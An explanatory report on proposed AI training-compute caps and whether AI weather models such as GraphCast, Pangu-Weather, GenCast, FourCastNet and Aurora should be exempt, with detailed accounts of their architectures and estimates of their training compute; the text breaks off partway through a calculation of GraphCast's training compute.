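# Should AI weather and climate models be exempt from caps on training compute?

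## What compute caps and AI weather models are

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation can be used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Proponents want to keep companies and governments from building systems that humans could not control. So far, these caps exist only in draft treaties and research papers.

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. The best known are GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, FourCastNet from Nvidia and its research partners, and Aurora from Microsoft. They have little obvious connection to the danger that worries the cap's proponents. But developers train them on the same kinds of chips as chatbots, using much the same methods, and a cap written only in terms of computation would apply to them too.

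An exemption (or carve-out) is a rule that excuses a class of models from a cap that would otherwise apply. Whether weather models should have one depends on three questions. Are their training runs large enough to need one, or will they be soon? Do the models' benefits justify an exemption, given the harm they could do? Would the exemption still cover what its drafters intended as algorithms, definitions and incentives change?

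### Counting computation

A computer trains a neural network by doing a vast amount of arithmetic on decimal numbers. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, keep the two apart with an example: an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, gets through 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. For a hundred such chips:

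100 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

This total is an upper bound, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At half the peak speed, it would be 9.4 × 10²¹. The A100's figure is also for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is slower with more precise 32-bit numbers. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method of measurement exists, but they do not think it matters much, because the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. That is a fair answer for a model far above the threshold, but for one close to it, a factor of two could decide whether the training run is legal.

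### Why some people want a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty under which states would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a fuller plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and leave small ones alone. Both drafts put the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, about fifty times the figure in the worked example above. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the same idea a "Compute Pause Button", which governments could implement by restricting access to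 chips or by regulating how the hardware operates.

Caps count operations instead of testing finished models for dangerous abilities mostly because of timing. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and has good reason to because the chips are expensive. Tests can't begin until there is a model to test, and the cap's proponents think that may be too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who obtains the model file can copy it, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

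Computation is also easier to monitor and restrict than data or algorithms, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms spread easily once published, whereas inspectors can count chips and sellers can withhold them. Large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

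Regulators also use training compute because it is linked to capability, which is the most important reason and the easiest to dispute. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. Heim and Koessler lay out the inference that regulators draw from them: more compute goes with lower error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Because each of these correlations is loose, they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would generally base the developer's obligations on the results, whereas a cap limits training compute without that examination.

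Scher and colleagues accept much of the uncertainty but argue that it calls for a low cap, because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities and setting the cap too high would do enormous harm. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A lower cap is more likely to cover models that nobody set out to ban.

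The claim that compute is easy to verify is only partly true today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing legal thresholds, which trigger duties such as reporting, rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose would need an inspection system that has yet to be built.

### Where exemptions come in

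A compute cap counts training operations, so a run on wind and temperature data counts the same as an equally large run on text and computer code, although the resulting models do very different things. This would do limited damage under Heim and Koessler's two-stage filter, because a harmless model could pass the second stage. A flat ban has no second stage, so any allowance for what a model does has to be in the rule from the start.

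Barnett briefly makes such an allowance, writing that some training runs should go ahead, for instance those with small compute budgets or those "aimed at narrow, safe domains". He adds that monitors would then have to verify that only approved work was running on the chips. This is a drawback, because Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage of compute that a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Confirming that a model is in fact a weather model would require looking at both.

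A model's subject can also be a reason for stricter treatment. A 2023 US executive order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Discussing that provision, Heim and Koessler say that a special threshold makes sense only if scaling laws hold in the field concerned and few enough developers exceed the threshold to be supervised. They were uncertain whether biology met these conditions. Their reasoning is not specific to biology, so the same conditions can be applied to weather models.

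### Forecasting by physics

Weather services made good forecasts long before they used neural networks. They used numerical weather prediction (NWP), which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Lynch's *Numerical Weather Prediction* sets out seven equations for seven unknowns: the three components of the wind, pressure, density, temperature and humidity. Three of the equations come from Newton's laws of motion, and the rest express the gas law and the conservation of energy, mass and water.

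No exact solution exists, so forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid and time into short steps. At each step the computer works out how fast every quantity is changing and moves the state forward a little. In one classic scheme the rule is

Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ₋₁ + 2Δt × F(Qₙ)

where Q is a quantity such as temperature, n numbers the steps, Δt is the length of a step, and F(Q) is the rate of change that the equations give. With simple schemes of this sort the step has to be short enough that a wave crosses no more than one grid cell at a time. Halving the grid spacing therefore quadruples the number of columns of air and doubles the number of steps, for about eight times the arithmetic. (Modellers have cleverer schemes that relax the limit, at the price of more work per step.)

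The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried the method by hand during the First World War. The pressure change he calculated was about a hundred times too large, mainly because his starting data were inaccurate and out of balance. The first computer forecasts were run on ENIAC in 1950, using a model that treated the atmosphere as a single layer with grid points 736 km apart.

Richardson's failure shows why forecasters take such care with the starting state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body widely regarded as the leader in the field, receives 800 million observations a day, but they do not cover every point of the grid, so it combines them with its own most recent short-range forecast. This procedure is called data assimilation. In the version Lynch describes, the computer searches for the state that minimises the sum of two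 penalties, one for departing from the earlier forecast and one for departing from the observations. Each penalty is weighted according to how much error forecasters expect in that source.

All this takes a great deal of computing. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on supercomputing, its machine in Bologna has over a million processors and runs at about 30 petaflops, or 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, it would perform roughly 9.5 × 10²³ operations in a year, almost as many as the draft treaties would allow for a single training run. A cap on training would not apply to this computing, because none of it is training.

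Forecasts also have a natural limit because the atmosphere is chaotic, and small errors in the starting state grow until, after some days, the forecast is useless. Forecasters deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starts or random changes along the way, which together give probabilities. Lynch describes an ECMWF ensemble of 51 runs. If a storm comes ashore in 20 of them, the forecast probability is about 40 per cent.

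### Reanalysis and ERA5

An AI weather model needs a long, consistent record of past weather. Raw observations do not provide one, because they are dense over Europe and sparse over the southern oceans, and the instruments keep changing. To fill the gaps, scientists produce a reanalysis by running one modern forecasting system over the old observations, so that the same physics and assimilation method produce the whole record. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes the result as "maps without gaps".

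Most developers of AI weather models use ERA5, the fifth reanalysis from ECMWF. It provides hourly data from January 1940 to the present on a 31 km grid with 137 levels up to a height of 80 km. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. For each twelve-hour window, the system adjusts a weather model's starting state until the model's run through the window fits the observations as closely as possible, allowing for errors in both. A short forecast from the adjusted state becomes the first guess for the next window.

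ERA5 is thus an estimate, and it is more accurate for some quantities than for others. Its monthly rainfall has a 77 per cent correlation with a separate rainfall dataset, up from 67 per cent for its predecessor. An AI model trained on ERA5 inherits the dataset's errors. It also inherits the physics indirectly, because a physical model filled in what the instruments missed.

### How an AI weather model works

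Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, deliberately trained a plain model without the special features that other developers add, which makes it a convenient example. One snapshot of their atmosphere consists of 71 variables, such as wind and temperature at various heights, on a grid of 721 × 1,440 points. That comes to about 74 million numbers. The network turns one snapshot into the next:

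uₙ₊₁ = F(uₙ; θ)

Here u is the snapshot, F is the network, and θ is its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the network takes the ERA5 snapshot for noon on some past day and predicts the snapshot for 6 p.m. The computer averages the squared differences between the prediction and the ERA5 snapshot for that hour, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average. It repeats this many times with other snapshots, from a set of about 300,000 hourly ones, without anyone writing Newton's laws into the network.

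To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as input. This is called a rollout, and a ten-day forecast takes forty steps of six hours. Errors build up because the network was trained on ERA5 snapshots, but after the first step its input is its own slightly wrong output. Developers counter this with extra training on several steps in a row, which improves long-range accuracy but blurs the forecast. When several outcomes are possible, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, and an average of storms in different places looks like a weak, smeared-out storm. Some newer models avoid the blur by producing an ensemble of forecasts from random draws.

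A trained network can produce a forecast orders of magnitude faster than an NWP system, often on a single chip. ECMWF has run its own machine-learning model alongside its physical one since February 2025, and an ensemble version since July 2025. For now, these models depend on NWP both for their training data and for the starting state of each forecast, which comes from data assimilation. The heavy computation for an AI model happens once, in training, rather than with every forecast as in NWP, and training is the part that a cap would limit.

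The argument over exemptions also involves the terms "foundation model" and "world model". A foundation model is one that its developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to several tasks. Microsoft describes Aurora this way, and has adapted it to air pollution and ocean waves as well as weather. A world model predicts how the state of some environment changes, so by that definition every AI weather model is a world model of the atmosphere. The term comes from research on agents, which can use such a model to try out actions before taking them. This is the source of the worry that a large enough model of the physical world might become a basis for general planning. The weather model described above predicts what the atmosphere will do, but does not take actions as input.

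## The developers' papers: how the five models work and what they learn from

An exemption for AI weather models would have to define them by things an inspector can check, such as their training data, their inputs and outputs, and the uses a developer can later adapt them to. Four of the five main models only forecast the weather, and each was trained on a single dataset. Aurora, the largest, was trained on several kinds of data, and its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves.

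### One sample of ERA5

Subramanian and colleagues trained their model on snapshots that each hold about 74 million numbers, 71 for every point on a global grid. The points are a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator, with 1,440 around the globe and 721 from pole to pole. At four bytes per number, one snapshot takes up 295 megabytes. It is like a picture of about one megapixel, but with 71 layers instead of a photograph's three (red, green and blue). One layer holds the temperature two metres above the ground, another the air pressure at sea level, and most of the rest hold wind, temperature and humidity at a series of heights. Forecasters label heights by pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). The 500 hPa level is where the pressure has fallen to about half its value at sea level, some 5.5 km up. A variable called geopotential records how high each of these levels lies at each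 point.

ERA5 offers much more than this. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) counts 21 variables at each of 37 pressure levels and another 262 at the surface, or 1,039 in all. Developers pick a small subset, largely because their chips have limited memory. FourCastNet uses 20 variables, Pangu-Weather 69, GenCast 84 and GraphCast 227, counting each level separately.

They also choose how many snapshots to use. ERA5 has one for every hour, but the developers of FourCastNet and GraphCast used four a day. FourCastNet's 37 years of training data therefore contain 54,020 snapshots. Pangu-Weather's developers used every hour of 39 years, or about 342,000 snapshots. Multiplying snapshots by numbers per snapshot gives about 1.1 trillion numbers for FourCastNet, 13 trillion for GraphCast and 24 trillion for Pangu-Weather. These totals overstate the differences in useful data, because the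 weather changes little from one hour to the next.

Extending the record back in time doesn't seem to help much. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, found little benefit from adding the years 1959 to 1978 and left them out. Adding recent years was more useful. They trained four versions on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested all four on the weather of 2021. The version trained to the end of 2020 gave better forecasts than the one that stopped in 2017. Each year adds only one more year of recent data, so a developer who wants much more has to look beyond ERA5, as Aurora's developers did.

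### FourCastNet and its successors

Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues at Nvidia, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several universities built the first of the five models, described in *FourCastNet* (2022). Earlier neural networks had forecast the weather on coarse grids, some with only 32 × 64 points for the whole planet, too few to show a hurricane. FourCastNet works on the quarter-degree grid. Its 20 variables include wind and temperature near the ground, conditions at four pressure levels, and the total water vapour in each column of air.

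The network first cuts the map into patches of 8 × 8 points, which gives 90 × 180 = 16,200 patches. Each patch holds 1,280 numbers (64 points times 20 variables), which the network converts into a list of 768 numbers called a token. It then has to pass information between patches, because the weather in one place depends on the weather elsewhere. A transformer, the design behind chatbots, normally does this by comparing every token with every other. With 16,200 tokens, each layer makes 262 million comparisons, and halving the grid spacing multiplies that number by 16.

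FourCastNet avoids the comparisons with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different lengths. In each layer the computer carries out three steps:

z = DFT(X)
z̃ = S(MLP(z))
y = IDFT(z̃) + X

Here X is the grid of tokens, DFT is the Fourier transform and IDFT is its inverse. MLP is a small neural network that adjusts the strength of each wave. S shrinks all the strengths slightly and sets the weakest to zero. Because each wave stretches across the whole map, adjusting one changes every patch. For N patches, the computation grows as N log N, whereas comparing every pair of patches grows as N². A second small network then processes each token separately. After twelve such layers, a final step turns the tokens back into a map of the weather six hours later.

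The developers first trained the network to predict one step ahead. They then trained it to predict two steps, using its first prediction as input for the second, and added the errors of the two steps together. A separate network estimates rainfall from the main network's output, because rainfall is zero in most places and very large in a few, which makes it hard to predict along with the other variables.

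Pathak and colleagues list the layer sizes, which allow a rough parameter count. The small networks that process single tokens have about 57 million weights (12 layers × 2 × 768 × 3,072). If the network stores a position label of 768 numbers for every patch, that adds 12 million, and the remaining parts bring the total to about 75 million.

The Fourier transform created its own problem by treating the map as a flat tile that repeats in every direction, so that the north pole borders the south pole. In *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023) attribute visible flaws in the output and a steady loss of energy from the simulated weather to this assumption. They replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the equivalent patterns on the surface of a ball. According to *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), shifting a pattern sideways makes sense on a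 plane, but the natural movement on a sphere is a rotation, which spherical harmonics are suited to. The new network, SFNO, could run for 1,460 steps, a full year of simulated weather, without breaking down. It is also bigger, with 433 million parameters according to Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*.

*FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes the next version, which produces an ensemble of forecasts that remain realistic at lead times of up to 60 days. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026) explains that the model alternates between layers that use spherical harmonics to capture waves spanning the globe and layers that use small local filters to capture details. FourCastNet 3's developers split both the network and the data across 1,024 or more chips, a method borrowed from physical models, which split the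 globe into regions. This matters more for caps because the model no longer has to fit into the memory of one chip, a limit that kept several of the other models small.

### Pangu-Weather

Bi and colleagues at Huawei thought earlier AI models lost accuracy for two reasons. The models treated the atmosphere as a stack of separate flat maps, although air rises, sinks and carries heat between levels, and they took too many small steps to reach a forecast several days ahead.

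Pangu-Weather takes in five variables at each of 13 pressure levels and four at the surface, or 13 × 5 + 4 = 69 values per grid point. The network divides the upper-air data into three-dimensional blocks, each two levels deep and four grid points on each side. It divides the surface data into flat patches and adds them as an extra level, which gives 8 × 360 × 181 = 521,280 tokens.

Pangu-Weather is a transformer, so it does compare tokens, by a calculation called attention:

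Attention(Q, K, V) = SoftMax(QKᵀ/√D + B) V

The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of D numbers. It multiplies one token's query with another's key to get a score for how much the other token matters to the first. SoftMax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new content is the weighted average of the values. Language models use the same formula to relate the words in a sentence.

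Comparing all 521,280 tokens with one another would take about 270 billion comparisons per layer, so Pangu-Weather compares tokens only inside windows of 144, which takes about 75 million. The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next, so information gradually spreads between neighbouring windows. This scheme, called a Swin transformer, comes from image recognition.

The term B is the part specific to weather. In image recognition, it depends only on how far apart two tokens are, because an object looks the same anywhere in a photograph. Air behaves differently at different latitudes and heights, so Bi and colleagues gave B a separate set of learned values for each band of latitude and each height, though not for each longitude. In the first layer, this requires 527 times as many values as the ordinary version. They report that the change made training faster, because the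 network no longer had to learn from scratch where on Earth each token was.

Pangu-Weather's developers trained four separate networks that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and they combine these to use as few steps as possible. A 23-hour forecast takes three steps of six hours, one of three hours and two of one hour. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps with the 24-hour network, compared with 28 steps of six hours or 168 steps of one hour. This also let them skip rollout training. The two-step version that FourCastNet used would have doubled the memory needed.

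Bi and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather's four networks have about 256 million parameters in total, while Yu and colleagues list 276 million. According to Yu and colleagues, the model was trained to reduce the average absolute error, which gives large misses less weight than squared error does. Bi and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes through the data because their budget ran out, though the networks were still improving.

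### GraphCast

Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried to correct the distortion of the flat map, but in another way. A quarter-degree grid has 1,440 points on every parallel, from the equator to the tiny circles around the poles, so a network that works directly on it uses much of its computation on the polar regions.

GraphCast does most of its computation on a mesh of triangles that covers the globe almost evenly. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. The developers divided each triangle into four smaller ones, pushed the new corners out onto the sphere, and did this six times. The final mesh has 40,962 corners, or nodes, about 110 km apart. They also kept the edges of all the coarser meshes, including the original ones, which are about 7,000 km long. That makes 327,660 edges, counting each direction separately. The long edges carry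 information between continents in a single step.

The network takes in two weather states, the present one and the one from six hours before, because early trials showed that two worked better than one and that a third added little. Each state has five surface variables and six upper-air variables at 37 levels:

(5 + 6 × 37) × 721 × 1,440 = 235,680,480 numbers

It also receives facts that need no forecasting, such as the time of day, the season, the incoming sunlight and which points are land.

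A forecast step then has three stages. In the first, each mesh node collects information from the grid points near it. In the second, the nodes exchange information along the edges in 16 rounds of what researchers call message passing. One round consists of two updates:

e′ = MLP(e, v_sender, v_receiver)
v′ = MLP(v, sum of all incoming e′)

The first update computes a message for each edge from the edge's current values and those of the two nodes it connects. The second adds up the messages that arrive at each node and computes a change to that node. The network then adds each message to its edge's old values and each change to its node's old values. In the third stage, each grid point collects information from the three corners of the triangle that contains it. The network outputs the change in the weather over six hours, and adding this to the present state gives the forecast.

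GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, fewer than any other model here whose size is known. Within a round, it uses one set of weights for every edge and another for every node, so a finer mesh adds computation but not parameters. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast reaches a given accuracy with fewer parameters than the other models they tested, but needs about as much computation per training step. A regulator therefore couldn't judge a weather model's training compute from its parameter count.

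During training, the computer minimises a weighted squared error:

error = average of s × w × a × (forecast − ERA5)²

The formula averages over forecasts, time steps and grid points, and sums over all 227 variables. The factor s puts the variables on a common scale by dividing by how much each usually changes in six hours. The factor a weights each point by the area it represents, so that the crowded points near the poles do not count too heavily. The factor w reflects the developers' choice of what the model should predict best. For the upper air, w rises with pressure, so the lower atmosphere, where people live and most of the air is, counts most. Levels at or above the 50 hPa height carry only 0.66 per cent of the total weight, and GraphCast does worse than the physical model there.

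The developers first trained the network for 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps. Over another 11,000 updates, they lengthened the training forecasts from two steps to twelve, adding one step every thousand updates, so that the network was finally learning from its errors over three days. This made longer forecasts more accurate but also blurrier, because the network averaged over possible outcomes.

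### GenCast

The blur can hide strong winds. Suppose tomorrow's wind in some place is equally likely to blow from the west or the east at 10 metres per second. A blurred forecast shows the average of the two, which is no wind, although it will certainly be windy. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in GraphCast, which strongly underestimates wind speeds. Many of them had worked on GraphCast, and they designed GenCast to predict a range of possible outcomes.

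GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It begins with a map of pure random noise in the shape of a weather state. The network repeatedly refines the noise, taking the current and previous weather as a guide, until it has a plausible change in the weather over the next twelve hours. Adding that change to the current state gives the next one. A 15-day forecast repeats the process 30 times, with new noise each time. In symbols, the probability of a whole forecast is

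p(X¹, …, X³⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = p(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × p(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × p(X³⁰ | X²⁹, X²⁸)

where X⁰ is the present weather, X⁻¹ the state before it, and each factor is one twelve-hour step. Different noise leads to a different but equally plausible forecast. Fifty runs make an ensemble of fifty sharp maps, and only their average is blurred. To represent doubt about the present weather as well, the developers also start the runs from slightly different initial states.

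To train GenCast, a diffusion model, Price and colleagues added a random amount of noise to real ERA5 states, had the network restore the originals, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. They trained it on single steps only, using data from 1979 to 2018. Each state has six surface variables and six upper-air variables at 13 levels, which makes 84 in all and about 87 million numbers. The design resembles GraphCast's, with a mesh in the middle, but the nodes exchange information by attention to their neighbours.

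GenCast's sharp forecasts take extra computation because it has to run the network many times to produce a single step. FourCastNet 3 is also meant to produce ensembles, and its developers claim it makes forecasts 8 to 60 times faster than diffusion methods.

### Aurora

Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast and five times as many as Pangu-Weather. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, wanted a model that could learn from datasets with different grids, variables and numbers of pressure levels (13 in one, for example, and 37 in another). The first four models can't do this because their developers fixed the list of inputs before training.

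Aurora solves the problem with a converter at each end. The first, called the encoder, takes in whatever variables, levels and resolution a dataset has and turns them into a standard three-dimensional representation. The encoder is a Perceiver, which uses attention to condense an input of any length into a fixed number of slots. A Swin transformer, the type of network Pangu-Weather uses, then moves the representation six hours forward. The second converter turns the result back into the variables the user asked for.

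The developers first pretrained Aurora on a mixture of reanalysis, climate simulations, archived forecasts, and analyses, which are the estimates of current weather that forecasting centres produce every few hours. The mixture covers more than a million hours, or about 114 years, while ERA5, which begins in 1940, holds about 760,000 hours. The climate simulations contain physically reasonable weather that never happened. Bodnar and colleagues report that accuracy improved as they added more datasets, especially for extreme values. In this stage Aurora learned only to predict the next six hours, and training minimised its average absolute error.

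Aurora's developers then trained it further on smaller datasets for particular purposes, which is called fine-tuning. Air pollution was the hardest to forecast. The European service that forecasts it, the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, adds several hundred chemical equations to ECMWF's weather model, which then takes about ten times as much computing to run. The service's best analyses were available only from October 2017 and came from a system that kept changing. Pollution is also heavily concentrated around cities, and emissions changed during the Covid-19 pandemic for reasons unrelated to the weather. The developers added older, less reliable reanalysis data from 2003 onwards, and trained Aurora to forecast five gases, including ozone and nitrogen dioxide, and three sizes of airborne particles.

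For ocean waves, the developers had data only from 2016 onward. The new variables included the height, direction and period of waves, and separate values for waves raised by local wind and for swell from distant storms. These quantities don't exist over land or sea ice, so the developers had to change the model to accept gaps in its input. They also fine-tuned Aurora to forecast the weather on a tenth-of-a-degree grid, which has about six times as many points as ERA5's quarter-degree grid.

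Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora on ECMWF's operational weather data, then tracked tropical cyclones without further training. A simple program followed each storm by finding the lowest sea-level pressure in successive forecasts. GraphCast's developers tracked storms in much the same way. A weather model can thus gain a new use without new training if someone writes a program to interpret its output.

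### Why only Aurora is a foundation model

The previous section defined a foundation model as one that learns first from broad data and then adapts to several tasks. Of the five models, only Aurora does both. FourCastNet's developers also described pretraining and fine-tuning, but both stages used the same ERA5 data and the same task, with a longer rollout in the second. Their rainfall model came closest to a new task, but it was a separate network trained on the first one's output.

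Fine-tuning alone doesn't make a model a foundation model either. Outside researchers have fine-tuned GraphCast on Canadian weather analyses, as the title of *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) indicates. But the model still predicts the same kind of thing from the same kind of input.

The best evidence that Aurora's pretraining carries over to new tasks comes from air pollution. Bodnar and colleagues trained one copy of the model from scratch on pollution data and fine-tuned a pretrained copy on the same data. The pretrained copy was better for every target, by 54 per cent on average. The pretraining was mostly about the weather, so what Aurora learned from it must have helped with pollution, which is reasonable because wind carries pollution. The test is weaker evidence for tasks that have no connection with the atmosphere.

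Others have since adapted Aurora further. *Xaurora* (2026) turns it into a diffusion-type model that can produce ensembles, with few changes to the network. Its developers set the new weights so that the modified network behaves exactly like the original Aurora before the extra training starts. They call Aurora and the earlier ClimaX two of the first foundation models of the atmosphere.

Bodnar and colleagues write that fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining and can be done with little data. If regulators exempted a large pretraining run because its purpose was weather forecasting, anyone who later obtained the model could fine-tune it for something else, probably with too little computation to come under the cap. So far, people have adapted Aurora only for tasks involving the atmosphere and the ocean.

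### Public weights, and the absence of language

Outsiders can do this only if the weights are released. Lam and colleagues published GraphCast's code and trained weights on GitHub. The CC BY 4.0 licence mentioned in their paper, which allows free use with attribution, covers the ECMWF data and not the weights. According to *Xaurora*, three versions of Aurora are public: a small, fast model, the large pretrained model, and the large model fine-tuned for operational weather forecasts. ECMWF's repository of AI weather models includes three of the five models that Yu and colleagues studied. Google DeepMind publishes forecasts from WeatherNext Gen, an operational version of GenCast, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

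The five models take in only physical quantities at a place and time and facts about the place, such as its latitude, and they output only physical quantities. None was trained on language, and none can take a written question. This is probably the clearest difference between them and the systems that proponents of a cap fear.

An inspector could tell these models from language models and image generators by their training data and their input and output variables, but not by their network design. Pangu-Weather and Aurora use the same attention formula as language models, and GenCast uses the same method as image generators.

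| Model | Year of first paper | Developer | Parameters | Training data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 2022 | Nvidia, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and universities | About 75 million (estimated from layer sizes) | ERA5, 1979–2015, every 6 hours | 20 variables in 6-hour steps; rain from a separate network |
| Pangu-Weather | 2022 | Huawei | About 256 million in four networks | ERA5, 1979–2017, every hour | 69 variables in steps of 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours |
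| GraphCast | 2022 | Google DeepMind | 36.7 million | ERA5, 1979–2017, every 6 hours (later versions up to 2020) | 227 variables in 6-hour steps |
| GenCast | 2023 | Google DeepMind | – | ERA5, 1979–2018 | Ensembles of 84 variables in 12-hour steps |
| Aurora | 2024 | Microsoft | 1.3 billion | Over a million hours of reanalysis, analyses, forecasts and climate simulations; then pollution, wave and high-resolution weather data | Weather in 6-hour steps, five gases, three sizes of particles, ocean waves |

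## Training compute estimated from hardware and from operation counts

Developers of weather models usually publish how many chips they used and for how long, but not the total FLOP. Estimating the total takes some care, and for GraphCast the two standard methods give results that differ by a factor of twenty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods. The Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of models above certain amounts of training compute, who therefore need to know how to calculate it. The Commission wrote the guidelines with chatbots and similar models in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for any neural network.

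### The two methods

The first method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips reached.

The second method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the network's design requires:

C = number of passes × operations per full pass

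In the forward half of a full pass, the network makes its prediction. In the backward half, the computer calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. For a large transformer-based language model, the formula for training compute reduces to C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward half takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward half takes roughly four more.

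The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from hardware or from operation counts, provided that the result is accurate to within 30 per cent as far as they can judge. It counts every operation equally, whether on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI training runs, uses both methods but prefers counting operations. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, hardware-based figures usually depend on a guess about utilisation, which can be wrong.

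### Chips, days and peak speed

GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, which Google designs for its own data centres. Each has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed throughout, the total would be:

32 chips × 2,419,200 seconds × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

The chip counts and running times for the other models are working assumptions and are less certain than GraphCast's. Each model's compute total changes in proportion to them.

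| Model | Chips | Running time | Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Total at peak speed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 64 A100 | 16 hours | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| GenCast | 32 TPU v5 | 5 days | 1.97 or 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 or 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Aurora | 32 A100 | 2.5 weeks | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | 4 weeks | 2.75 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Pangu-Weather | 192 V100 | 4 × 16 days | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
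| FourCastNet 3 | 1,024 H100 | 78 hours | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

GenCast has two entries because Google made two versions of the TPU v5, one more than twice as fast as the other. The Aurora row covers only pretraining, and the FourCastNet 3 row covers only the main stage of training.

Pangu-Weather's total is large mainly because it has four networks to train. Each took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so under a rule that applied to each training run separately, each would count for a quarter of the figure in the table. The networks were trained on V100 chips, which are two generations older than the H100. Training took about 12,300 V100-days on these assumptions, compared with about 2,500 for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that Epoch AI uses as a worked example.

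The peak speeds are slightly uncertain, because they apply to 16-bit arithmetic and developers do not always say which number format they used. In an example from Epoch AI, the compute estimate for a model trained on a single V100 could change fourfold depending on the format.

FourCastNet 3 has the highest total, although it trained for little more than three days. A cluster of 1,024 H100s performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second at peak speed. At that rate, the cluster would take eleven days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban in the draft treaties.

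### GraphCast, operation by operation

Subramanian and colleagues estimated GraphCast's training compute by the second method. They loaded the published model into JAX, Google's software for numerical computing, which can report how many operations a program performs. One forward pass, which advances the weather by six hours, takes 2.97 × 10¹³ FLOP. They then used the training schedule that Lam and colleagues had published, with 300,000 updates on batches of 32 examples each:

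2.97 × 10¹³ × 32 × 300,000 ≈ 2.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP

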